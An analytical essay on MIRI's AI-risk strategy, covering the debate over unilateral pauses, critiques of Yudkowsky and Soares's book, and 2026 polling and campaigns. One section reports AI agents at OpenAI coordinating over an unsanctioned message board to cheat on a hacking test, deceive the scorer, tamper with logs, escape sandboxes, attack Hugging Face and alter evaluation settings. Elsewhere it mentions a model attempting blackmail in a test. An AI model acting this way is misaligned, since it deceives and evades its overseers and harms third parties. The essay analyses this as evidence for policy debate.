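The lead matters because safety is expensive. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that companies can reduce the danger by monitoring their systems more closely during training or by delaying whenever a situation looks risky, but only a company that is ahead and has some market power can afford to. If the leaders stopped today, he writes, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks. Decker supports Alexander's case but seems less worried, and he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. The AI firm Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says this did not affect his views.

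MIRI's 2017 plan also relied on a careful project with a comfortable lead, though MIRI set much stricter conditions than Alexander does. He accepts a much hastier project because he is comparing it with what the competitors would do.

SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Alexander defines it as the view that this is the only ethical course, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". According to the definition that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes from the post, supporters of SURA make three demands:

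- Companies that take alignment seriously must stop, whether or not they expect their rivals to continue.
- Employees who take it seriously should quit such companies, even if they work on alignment and think their employer is better than its competitors.
- Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect other countries to race on.

Alexander thinks Plan A is the best plan and that people should try it, but he objects that it probably won't happen. A large share of the futures in which humanity survives are therefore ones in which Plan C worked. Plan A needs public awareness, politicians who understand the subject, and technology for checking that everyone is keeping an agreement, while Plan C needs the leading companies to care about alignment. If the most worried engineers leave a company, less worried ones will make its decisions, and if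 the most worried company stops, a less worried one will take the lead.

He thinks SURA wrecks Plan C for a better chance at Plan A. He prefers the traditional strategy of supporting Plan A while preparing for Plan C as well as possible. He also argues that SURA is bad for Plan A itself.

He thinks SURA makes sense only to someone who holds some combination of four beliefs: that alignment is close to hopeless, at least under Plan C; that racing is wrong in itself; that racing uses up valuable time; and that resignations help bring about a pause. He says effective altruists and rationalists now have a consensus in favour of SURA. That is hard to reconcile with what the movement funds, since its largest funder proudly reports training people who then join the companies.

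### When is the trade worth making?

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Plan A has a 10% chance of happening, and that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving if it does. If it doesn't happen, everything depends on Plan C, which works 30% of the time. The overall chance of survival is then

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.35.

Plan C is much worse than the alternative, but it supplies 27 of those 35 percentage points because people have to fall back on it nine times out of ten.

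Now suppose a campaign raises the chance of Plan A from 10% to 15% and, by driving careful people out of the companies, makes Plan C less likely to work. Let *g* be the increase in the chance of a pause, *a* the new chance of a pause, *s* the chance of survival with a pause, *c* the original chance of survival without one, and *d* the damage to *c*. The campaign does more good than harm if

*g*(*s* − *c*) > (1 − *a*)*d*.

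With these numbers, the campaign is worthwhile as long as it takes less than about 2.9 percentage points off Plan C's 30%.

| Chance that Plan C works, before and after the campaign | Overall survival before | Overall survival after |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, falling to 28% | 35.0% | 35.8% |
| 30%, falling to 25% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| 2%, falling to 0% | 9.8% | 12.0% |

Someone who thinks Plan C has only a 2% chance of working should support the campaign even if it destroys Plan C. MIRI is close to this position, because it thinks a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. Someone who thinks Plan C has a 30% chance of working has to estimate how much a particular campaign would damage it, and a few percentage points either way can change whether they should support the campaign.

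The example leaves out the possibility that the race Plan C requires will bring superintelligence closer and leave governments less time to negotiate. If it does, Plan C makes Plan A less likely, and Plan C's supporters should count that as a disadvantage.

### Arguments about the odds

Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that survival may well depend on Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that the two plans conflict as often as Alexander thinks. Educating politicians, for example, can help both. He accepts that extreme forms of SURA could hurt Plan C, but expects reasonable ones to help it on balance, though he isn't sure. In the example, *d* would then be negative, and the campaign would do no net harm to Plan C. Alexander's claim that SURA hurts Plan A would make *g* negative, so the campaign would have no benefit to weigh against any harm to Plan C. Neither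 man has measured these effects.

Mowshowitz also argues that even if the world as a whole should pursue Plan A and prepare for Plan C, each organisation doesn't have to do both. A small group with a talent for one can leave the other to people who are better at it, and this argument fits MIRI well.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) complains that Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause and that Alexander admitted this only deep into the post. In Irving's stronger version, a leading company announces that it has stopped training more capable systems. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, moves its researchers to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if nobody else follows. The company would lose some of its lead but keep its careful staff. This would do far less harm to Plan C than closing down permanently,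 and it might show that a pause is possible.

A common alternative to a unilateral pause is for a company to promise that it will stop if all the others do. Irving disputes that such a promise is easier to obtain. To keep it, a company has to judge from ambiguous evidence what its rivals are doing and why, and then act on that judgement, and companies seldom act on such evidence. A chief executive at least knows how to carry out a simple decision to stop for a while.

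Doubts about Plan C itself may be more damaging. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) believes that Anthropic is in effect following something like Plan C, and expects it to have less than a month of lead to spend on alignment. That is very little time for a problem that MIRI thinks could take generations. CA23 also believes that Anthropic's commercial success gives it influence over policy, and that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. People who want to work with the companies can point to those benefits even if the final pause lasts only a few weeks.

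### Arguments about ethics

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objects mainly on moral grounds, and draws on Alexander's own older essays. Alexander used to argue that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that. He also preferred "asymmetric" weapons, such as honest debate, which work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Racing to build a dangerous technology because you trust yourself more than your rivals is not such a weapon, since any company or country can give the same reason, and if they all do, they all race. Buterin thinks that Plan C, despite its careful tone, is much the same in practice as openly trying to dominate the world. He has only medium confidence in any of this.

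He also describes SURA more gently than Alexander does, as quitting a reckless company and explaining your concerns to the media and governments. His description omits unilateral national bans and the lack of any fallback, the parts Alexander finds hardest to accept.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply. Alexander repeated that his first choice is for everyone, including governments, to agree on a mutual pause, and that his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He rejects surrendering alone after an honest attempt at a bargain has failed. Similarly, he would like every country to give up nuclear weapons together but would not ask one to disarm while its enemies stay armed, and he thinks war is evil but would not tell good people to desert the Ukrainian army.

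Pace offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a second group arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it then breaks up the cartels' forces itself, should reward the second group or arrest its members as well. In the other, an AI safety company's rival is building a doomsday device, and the company decides to build one too because its staff are more upstanding and "slightly smarter about safety".

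Pace and Alexander still disagree largely about odds. Ukraine's army does not endanger all of humanity by fighting, whereas Pace's second group creates the same kind of danger it claims to prevent. Which comparison fits depends on how much safer a careful company's superintelligence would be than a careless one's. Pace assumes it would be only "slightly" safer, while Alexander assumes in his examples that it would be much safer.

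But some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on the probabilities. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a careful company would have a 20% chance of killing everyone and a careless one a 60% chance. Someone who judges acts only by their results would want the careful company to win. Someone else could say that nobody may impose a 20% risk of death on billions of people who never agreed to it, however badly others behave. Mowshowitz does not usually reason from fixed moral rules, but he thinks building something that might kill everyone breaks them.

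### How far Alexander disagrees with MIRI

MIRI's staff do not seem to have answered "Against SURA" publicly. Rob Bensinger, who works on MIRI's communications, had argued with Alexander about related questions earlier in the year, speaking for himself. He thought effective altruism had probably done more good than harm on AI risk, though he was highly uncertain. When asked about the bad parts, he criticised Anthropic and the entanglements of effective altruists, especially Open Philanthropy.

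MIRI's main demand is an international halt, which is a form of Plan A, so Alexander supports the goal. His complaint applies to MIRI only where its advocacy pushes careful people to leave the race before anyone else has agreed to stop. MIRI and Alexander have also appeared on the same side of a protest. *Michael Trazzi's quick takes* describes a July march on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose organisers asked the companies' heads to promise to stop work on stronger models if China and all the other big AI developers stopped too. Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups and listed Soares among the speakers. He also quoted Alexander, who wrote that about half the participants came from "our conspiracy" and that this was how such a protest had to work.

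Agreement about money is also possible. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) exchanged and revised statements on how to divide money and effort between these goals. By the end, each had persuaded the other on many points, without either having to believe that the danger was small.

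## The case that the danger has not been shown

Alexander and Buterin disagree about how to respond to the danger, but both take it very seriously. Other critics think MIRI has not shown that the danger exists, or at least that it is nearly as large as MIRI believes. This should concern MIRI's donors in particular, because they are paying mainly to spread one argument. If that argument is badly wrong, a successful campaign would deprive the world of the benefits of more advanced AI and give it nothing in return.

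### The book's argument

Yudkowsky and Soares argue at length in their book that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares start from how little engineers understand the systems they train. According to Kraus's review, they compare engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will affect what it does. They then argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things, in the sense that the chess engine Stockfish wants to win because it defends its queen when doing so helps it win. They don't mean that the system has feelings.

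What a system wants may be only loosely related to what its trainers rewarded. For example, evolution favoured people who survived and had children, but their descendants crave ice cream. A superintelligence with similarly odd wants would have little use for humans, who take up resources and might try to switch it off. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would easily win a conflict, because it could think much faster than people, copy itself in minutes and find strategies nobody had anticipated.

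Finally, they argue, as Yudkowsky did in TIME, that people get only one try. Engineers can test their methods safely only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the methods then have to work the first time on a system strong enough to do so.

### Is there any evidence for it?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply on behalf of Mechanize, the AI company they founded. A halt would presumably hurt their business, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong. They complain that the book is full of parables and almost empty of evidence. In the chapter on why AI systems would end up with the wrong goals, they found about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens, over 1,400 words about an imaginary company training an AI called Mink, and effectively no research on real systems.

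Critics accept that nobody can produce an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. But they think a theory about how training works should make testable predictions about the systems companies train today.

The book's online supplement does list some real cases. For example, Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in a test, Grok praised Hitler, and ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is what one would expect if AI systems have "alien drives". Barnett and his co-authors answer that every case on the list is recognisably human behaviour, and point out that Hitler was a real person. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that millions of people use AI systems every day without catching them plotting to kill everyone.

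One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the word "alien" was a distraction. People already want different things, the reader argued, and any one person who became superintelligent would probably be a disaster for the rest. This is a good reply, because the danger depends on what a superintelligence wants and how much power it has, and its wants need not be strange. But it is awkward for MIRI's leaders, who hope that smarter humans will solve alignment. Barnett and his co-authors press them on this, arguing that if it would be acceptable to create superintelligent humans, it should be acceptable to create superintelligent AI systems that are morally similar to humans.

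The Mechanize essay's complaint about falsifiability is more serious. Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly behaviour is weak evidence about a chatbot's goals, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. The essay compares this to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone. That is possible, the essay argues, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

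The comparison isn't quite fair. People know a great deal about coworkers in general, including how seldom they poison each other, and they have no such record for minds much more capable than their own. Still, friendly behaviour should count for something, and a little arithmetic shows how much. The rule for updating on evidence is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the theory is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false).

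To take invented numbers, suppose someone gives the book's theory a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, and thinks friendly chatbots were 60% likely if the theory is true and 90% likely if it is false. Seeing friendly chatbots changes the odds to 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or 2 to 3, so the chance that the theory is true falls to 40%. If the theory's defenders insist that friendly chatbots were 90% likely on their view too, then seeing them supports neither the theory nor the optimists.

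So whether a theory can be tested depends on which rival it is compared with. People who expected AI to become general and capable of acting by itself have predicted better than those who thought this impossible in their lifetimes. But they have made far fewer predictions that would distinguish their view from that of optimists who expected the same kind of AI and thought it would turn out fine. Barnett and his co-authors are right that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easily companies would get language models to behave in a friendly way. That failure should lower confidence in the theory somewhat, though it can't refute a claim about systems that don't exist yet.

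Another commenter on the forum objected to the demand for evidence itself. If an argument shows that a danger follows from what a future system will be like, the commenter argued, it makes no sense to dismiss it because the danger has not appeared yet, since the relevant behaviour might appear only in very capable systems. This is true of the form of the argument, but at least one of its premises, that training gives a system goals its trainers did not intend, is an ordinary empirical claim.

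The book supports that premise largely by comparing training to evolution, and the Mechanize essay is at its best in answering this comparison. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts every number in the network directly. Barnett and his co-authors think gradient descent is more like the way a brain learns than like evolution. A child who grows up where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably think so too, and in that case, they write, "you do get what you train for".

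A defender can reply that finer control doesn't settle which goal a system learns. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour later, whether or not the training adjusts each number separately. In the book's supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise hold that training an AI while it is young has little bearing on what it pursues once it matures. This reply shows that training could go wrong, but not that it nearly always will, which is close to what the book's argument requires.

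### Does everything depend on one try?

Clara Collier reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk* in September 2025, under the title *More Was Possible*. She worries about superintelligence herself, but she thinks the book leaves out the premise its argument depends on, which is that AI will go rapidly from below the human level to far above it. MIRI used to argue for this at length, but she says the book gives it only two sentences in the introduction.

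Collier thinks the idea that people get only one try at making powerful AI safe depends on sudden progress, since gradual progress would let them learn from slightly weaker systems first. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but Collier points out that it has spent years there. The Mechanize essay similarly argues that AI systems may spend a long time being hard to shut down but unable to conquer the world, as Microsoft is now.

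In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, an alignment researcher replies that the argument doesn't need a sudden jump. If an asteroid were heading for Earth and there were time for only one attempt to deflect it, everything engineers already know about spacecraft would be relevant, but it wouldn't give them a second attempt. Similarly, people may learn something useful from an AI that tries to take over and fails, but they can't gain experience that way with an AI strong enough to succeed.

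The story in the book supports this reading. A reader noted in the LessWrong discussion of *More Was Possible* that Sable, the fictional AI that destroys humanity, decides it can't make itself much smarter yet because it hasn't solved its own alignment problem. It becomes a true superintelligence only after it starts a pandemic.

So Collier is wrong that the whole argument collapses without a sudden jump, but she is right that the speed of progress affects how likely people are to fail. An engineer who has deflected a hundred slightly smaller asteroids still gets only one attempt at the big one, but most people would think that engineer's chances were good. The researcher accepts that a long period with weaker systems would help, and wants the world to go slowly partly for that reason. The chance of failure then depends on how well lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones.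 The researcher says it is hard to know whether the first dangerous superintelligence will resemble current models. Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident than that about the final result.

Collier also accuses them of using evidence selectively. In 2006 Yudkowsky expected programmers to design AI by hand, and concluded that it would probably kill everyone. In 2025 he and Soares cited the fact that engineers grow AI as a reason to expect the same outcome. They could consistently answer that they have two separate reasons for fear, one that applies to any superintelligence and another that applies to the present way of making one. But readers can fairly ask what discovery about AI would make Yudkowsky and Soares more hopeful, and Collier didn't find an answer in the book.

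### Kraus's three questions

Kraus is the mildest of these critics. He thinks extinction is possible, but in his view the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

On alignment, Kraus notes that evolution had no engineer who could stop the process, run tests and make changes. He also thinks people might use AI to speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans can't tell which proposed solutions are right. This is a serious problem for any plan to hand the whole job to an AI, but less so if many weaker systems each do a small part and people can check the results, which Kraus thinks is hard to rule out.

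On the second question, he argues that the story of Sable suggests several ways to stop such an AI. Better security could keep it from stealing a copy of itself, stricter laboratories could keep it from making a plague, and cheap language models could watch its messages for signs of a plot. Other AI systems might also oppose it. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that these systems could cooperate with each other and leave humans out.

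On the third, Kraus finds the world around Sable too passive. Its makers do no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful rules, and nobody suspects AI of causing a plague that lasts for years. He expects visible trouble to frighten people into acting sooner. The authors reply that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks". That may be true, but it fits poorly with MIRI's own strategy, since Bourgon's 2024 plan relied partly on a serious accident making officials more willing to act.

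The three questions give a rough estimate of the chance of extinction. It is the chance that alignment fails, times the chance that a misaligned AI then wins, times the chance that nothing people do beforehand prevents this, with the chance of each event estimated assuming the earlier ones happen.

| Chance given to each step | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 99.8% | about 99.4% |

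Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. To reach that figure, one has to be almost certain of every step in the argument, and Kraus has good reason to call that premature. But someone who gives each of the three steps a 50% chance still ends up with one chance in eight that everyone dies. By comparison, *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that when AI Impacts surveyed nearly 3,000 AI experts in late 2023, their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%.

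Defenders of the book often argue for a lower estimate of the risk than the book does. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that optimists also need a long chain of claims to be true, that hardly anyone can be more than 90% confident in the whole chain, and that a race to superintelligence therefore has at least a double-digit chance of ruining the world. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, responded that the book doesn't argue for a 10% chance of ruin and that he was not arguing against one. He added that he knows nobody who believes both that the risk is 10% and that only a global moratorium could reduce it.

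MacAskill is right about what the book claims. But the weaker claim may be enough for a donor. Kraus himself writes that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, however, also has to ask whether better security, testing and alignment research would remove most of it with less sacrifice than a halt.

### The agents of 2026

When these reviews appeared, the debate was about chatbots and thought experiments. By the book's first anniversary, in September 2026, Yudkowsky and colleagues had much more evidence to cite. The title of their retrospective suggests they think the world has moved closer to what they warned of. They mention the hacking ability that Anthropic found in its Mythos model, but their most striking evidence is what AI agents did at OpenAI that summer. They write that several secret AI "civilizations" arose one after another, that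 their members coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and that some agents took "self-sacrificial action".

Independent investigators largely confirm the coordination. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (environments meant to isolate them) used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task in a hacking test called ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it, and tried to tamper with logs.

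About 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, or perhaps one agent that had started several others (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026).

The claim about several civilizations in a row is less secure. The word "civilization" comes from *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026). He put the story together from the investigators' report and OpenAI's own. The investigators looked only at the group that attacked Hugging Face, but Patel says a later group took over part of OpenAI. In OpenAI's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. That is alarming, but "civilization" suggests something much bigger and longer-lasting.

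The talk of self-sacrifice is mostly interpretation. In *Import AI 471*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) also saw "a kind of selflessness" in the agents, and became much more worried about people losing a conflict with machines. But he was reading the same reports, so his agreement isn't separate evidence. Patel writes that OpenAI had been training the model to collaborate and to keep trying when a task seemed impossible. An agent trained this way might give up its own chance of success to help the group succeed without caring about the other agents, much as Stockfish will sacrifice a knight to win. At least one agent also saw what another was doing, called it malicious and declined to take part, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

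The attack weakens some of the optimists' arguments. Kraus hoped that AI systems would keep each other in check, but hundreds of separate systems joined the plot, though the agent that refused slightly supports his view. Barnett and his co-authors trusted companies to notice problems and patch them. According to Patel, the first group of agents was wiped out and a second formed from its remains, while people at OpenAI still knew little about how far the conspiracy went.

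The evidence on goals is mixed. OpenAI trained for persistence and teamwork and got both, which fits the Mechanize view of training. It also got hacking and deception that nobody had asked for, which fits the book. But much of the deception Greenblatt describes was an attempt to get cheats past a scoring system, as a dishonest student might. Barnett and his co-authors had already named reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating) as one of the most plausible risks from AI.

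The incident is therefore strong evidence that agents can act against their makers' intentions, together and on a large scale, before anyone understands what is going on. It is weak evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone, because these agents were far from superintelligent, they put much of their effort into cheating on a test, and people did find out. The argument for extinction still depends on the book's theory about what goals much more capable systems would have.

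Critics who ask for better evidence may not get it in time. Cotra calls the attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last one. If the next group of agents is good enough at hiding, no one could tell from a lack of further known incidents whether companies had solved the problem or could no longer detect it.

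## What the book and the campaigns have achieved

Since 2024, MIRI's main aim has been to get people to act on the evidence they already have, which matters a lot if better evidence may not arrive in time. Millions of people have now seen its leaders make their case, and a few members of Congress have responded in public. But nobody has measured how many people changed their minds because of MIRI, and so much else happened in AI in 2026 that opinion polls can't isolate its effect.

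### The book and its launch

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is MIRI's biggest public success so far. It reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list when it came out in September 2025, and Audible and The New Yorker named it among the year's best books, according to MIRI (2025). Journalists tended either to call it a must-read or to dismiss it.

People with very different backgrounds endorsed the book, including the actor Whoopi Goldberg, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and Yoshua Bengio. A retired three-star general and several former directors of the White House National Security Council also praised it, which suited MIRI's plan to reach people with national security experience. This range is useful to MIRI because its policy would need support from both American parties. But people can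 recommend the book without supporting its call for a treaty imposing a halt.

Yudkowsky and Soares gave many interviews, including to Ezra Klein, Sam Harris and the science presenter Hank Green, and their appearances drew millions of views. The book also has a long online supplement, and MIRI published an annotated draft treaty on the book's website when the book came out.

By mid-2026 the book was available in seven other languages, and MIRI expected German and Mandarin editions later in the year. The Mandarin edition could matter a good deal if it reaches readers in mainland China, since a halt would need the Chinese government's agreement. MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting the book than it earned from it, and accepts the loss because it wanted the book to raise an alarm.

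### The campaigns of 2026

MIRI planned to write less new material in 2026 and to help other people use what it already had. Its first big effort of the year was to promote *The AI Doc*, a documentary about AI made by others, which opened in American cinemas in March. MIRI urged its supporters to buy tickets for the first weekend, because a strong opening persuades more cinemas to show a film. The filmmakers told MIRI that the film had sold around 80,000 tickets in ten days, more than the average documentary sells in its whole run. MIRI admitted that this was not yet a critical mass.

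MIRI's only part in making *The AI Doc* was two interviews with its staff, though it can claim some credit for the ticket sales.

The news channel AI StopWatch, by contrast, is MIRI's own work, with news and commentary seven days a week, a daily digest and a podcast. Its writers also cover jobs, robots, privacy and low-quality AI content, which is a change for an organisation that usually writes only about the risk of extinction. MIRI hopes readers who come for those subjects will be more willing to listen to its views on the long-term danger.

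MIRI's action page asks readers to urge their representatives to push for an international pause on frontier AI development. It also asks them to pledge to march in Washington, in a march that will happen only if 100,000 other people also pledge. This condition removes a common reason for staying at home, the fear that few others will come, but it also means that 60,000 pledges would produce no march. The organiser of July's march on the AI companies in San Francisco expected about 200 people, so MIRI is hoping for a crowd 500 times as large.

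In November, MIRI began what looks like its most expensive campaign. It made a short film with the agency Don't Panic, and planned to show it in cinemas and put up outdoor advertisements in New York. The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, imitates the terms and conditions that people agree to online without reading. The first term is that AI systems are already escaping their makers' control, followed by an account of the attack on Hugging Face. Other terms are that the companies don't understand how their systems work, that they keep breaking their safety promises, and that all this "will very likely kill everyone". Visitors can refuse the terms by adding their names.

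In a statement that rcc quotes, Bourgon complains that "the public never agreed to the risks" of superintelligence. People need to believe much less to accept this argument about consent than to accept the book's argument. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 5% would reject the book's conclusion but could easily agree that companies should not take that chance with other people's lives.

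The critic who complained that the film never explains the danger thought it stirred up feelings about human extinction, which almost everyone already opposes, and then asked people to stop superintelligence without connecting the two. The critic did not object to emotional advertising itself. One reply was that many people respond better when the emotion comes first and the arguments later. Another was that any advertising is better than none, because a lack of it suggests that few people care. The criticism and both replies are guesses about how strangers will react, which MIRI could test by showing them the film.

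### How much the attention is worth

Sales and views are the weakest evidence that MIRI has persuaded anyone. MIRI said in March 2026 that the book might never have become a New York Times bestseller without help from its community, so the ranking partly reflects the enthusiasm of people who already agreed. A million views of an interview with Soares may include many views from people who watched for two minutes and dismissed him.

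It is also unclear how long the attention lasted. MIRI told donors in December 2025 that mainstream coverage of the AI industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence, and that strangers seemed more aware of the problem and took it more seriously. But the following year, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* introduced an interview with Soares by saying that people had started using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties, and had "just stopped talking about the end of the world".

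A poll taken before the summer's incidents helps reconcile the two impressions. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but ranked other issues higher. So nine months after the book came out, a large minority held something like its conclusion, but hardly any of them were going to vote on it.

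### What members of Congress have said

Politicians' remarks are somewhat better evidence, because politicians are the people MIRI most needs to persuade. MIRI reported in 2025 that various members of Congress had said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking, and that its conversations with policymakers were more productive than a year earlier. It did not name the members, and their remarks may have been partly politeness. MIRI also said it did not yet know how much of this would lead to action.

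Yudkowsky and colleagues recall that Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January 2026. Harvard Law School's *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026), a notice for a talk, mentions citations of the book in Congress and in Britain's House of Lords. These show that the book reached legislators, but they may have cited it to support opinions they already had.

Senator Bernie Sanders is probably the best example of MIRI's influence, though MIRI shares the credit with other researchers who briefed him. Soares and Yudkowsky helped to brief him early in the year, and on 30 April he hosted an online forum called "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation". He compared the problem to nuclear weapons and wanted to bring countries together to deal with it, which is close to MIRI's own position. But Sanders, one of MIRI's most sympathetic listeners,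 also told his audience that there had been "no serious discussion about this existential threat" in the Senate, which was discouraging after more than two years of MIRI's new strategy.

By September other politicians were also alarmed, though they usually asked for less. Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had rules, mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). A company could meet these conditions and still continue working towards superintelligence.

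### What the polls show

Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for POLITICO on 13–15 September 2026 about the risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called this "almost certain", 20% considered the risk significant and 26% moderate. Headlines reported the combined figure of 63%.

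Public First also found that 48% of respondents thought AI is "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue because of the benefits. A pause was more popular than continuing even among Trump voters, 44% of whom supported it, compared with 58% of Harris voters. That narrow gap may be the best news in the poll for a group that needs support from both parties.

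The margin of error is 2.2 percentage points, but the wording of a question can easily shift the results by more. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, gave respondents four options for what US companies should do. Only 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Some of the people who supported a pause in Public First's poll would probably have chosen "slow down" if it had been an option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

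Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That is higher than POLITICO's 63%, but people can easily say they are "somewhat concerned" about almost any disaster. When Quinnipiac made people choose, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm by themselves. MIRI's argument is mainly about the second danger, so many people who want tighter control of AI may want it for reasons that have little to do with MIRI, and a law against misuse might satisfy them.

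Americans do want some control over AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% said they would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported similar concern about the pace of development in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which eight in ten wanted to keep AI under human control.

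None of these questions describes the international agreement that MIRI wants, which might have to last for decades. A person who wants American companies to pause for a year might oppose an agreement with international inspectors, or might prefer it because it would also bind China. A useful poll would describe the agreement and its drawbacks, then ask whether people still wanted it.

In June, 27% of registered voters told The Argument that extinction was likely. In September, 63% of adults told Public First that they saw at least a moderate risk. Someone who puts the chance at 10% could answer no to the first question and yes to the second, so the two figures don't show that fear of extinction more than doubled over the summer.

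Repeated questions measure change much better. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers barely changed, with 53% expecting more harm in September. This suggests the summer's news did not simply make people gloomier about AI in general, though it may have changed their views on extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) described a faster change in a poll of 18–21 September. It also found a wider party gap than POLITICO had, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

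The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) may turn out to be the most useful series. The center asked the same core questions of about 1,300 adults in February and March and of a similar number in June and July. Its panel is drawn from a random sample of the population rather than from volunteers. The second round ended on 19 July, before OpenAI had said much about what its agents were doing. A third round with the same questions would show how far opinion moved afterwards.

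### Why MIRI can't simply take the credit

Even a perfect series of polls would show only that opinion had changed, not whether MIRI had changed it, and MIRI was far from the only influence on opinion in 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the AI companies of building something that could kill everyone, as The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026) recounts. His announcement had 169 million views on X within about a week, according to a copy of the post in Osterhout (2026), *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*. Views on X overstate the size of an audience, but MIRI considered it a success to reach millions over several months. Public First began its poll five days after Coxon resigned.

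The attack on Hugging Face had been in the news since the summer. AI companies had also been frightening people. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a July commercial about asking the "hard questions." By September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower development. In the POLITICO poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who give such warnings believe them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

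MIRI's November film cannot have affected a poll in September. The book, the interviews and AI StopWatch all came early enough to have affected it, but so did other possible influences, so timing alone cannot show which of them had an effect.

The causes may also have worked together. Someone who had read the book would probably have seen the Hugging Face attack as a sign of worse to come sooner than someone who hadn't, and a journalist who had interviewed Soares might have covered it differently. MIRI's earlier work could then have made the summer's news more persuasive without producing a separate rise in concern. This is roughly what Bourgon had hoped for in 2024, but the theory is also very convenient for MIRI, because it would fit a year of unchanged opinion just as well.

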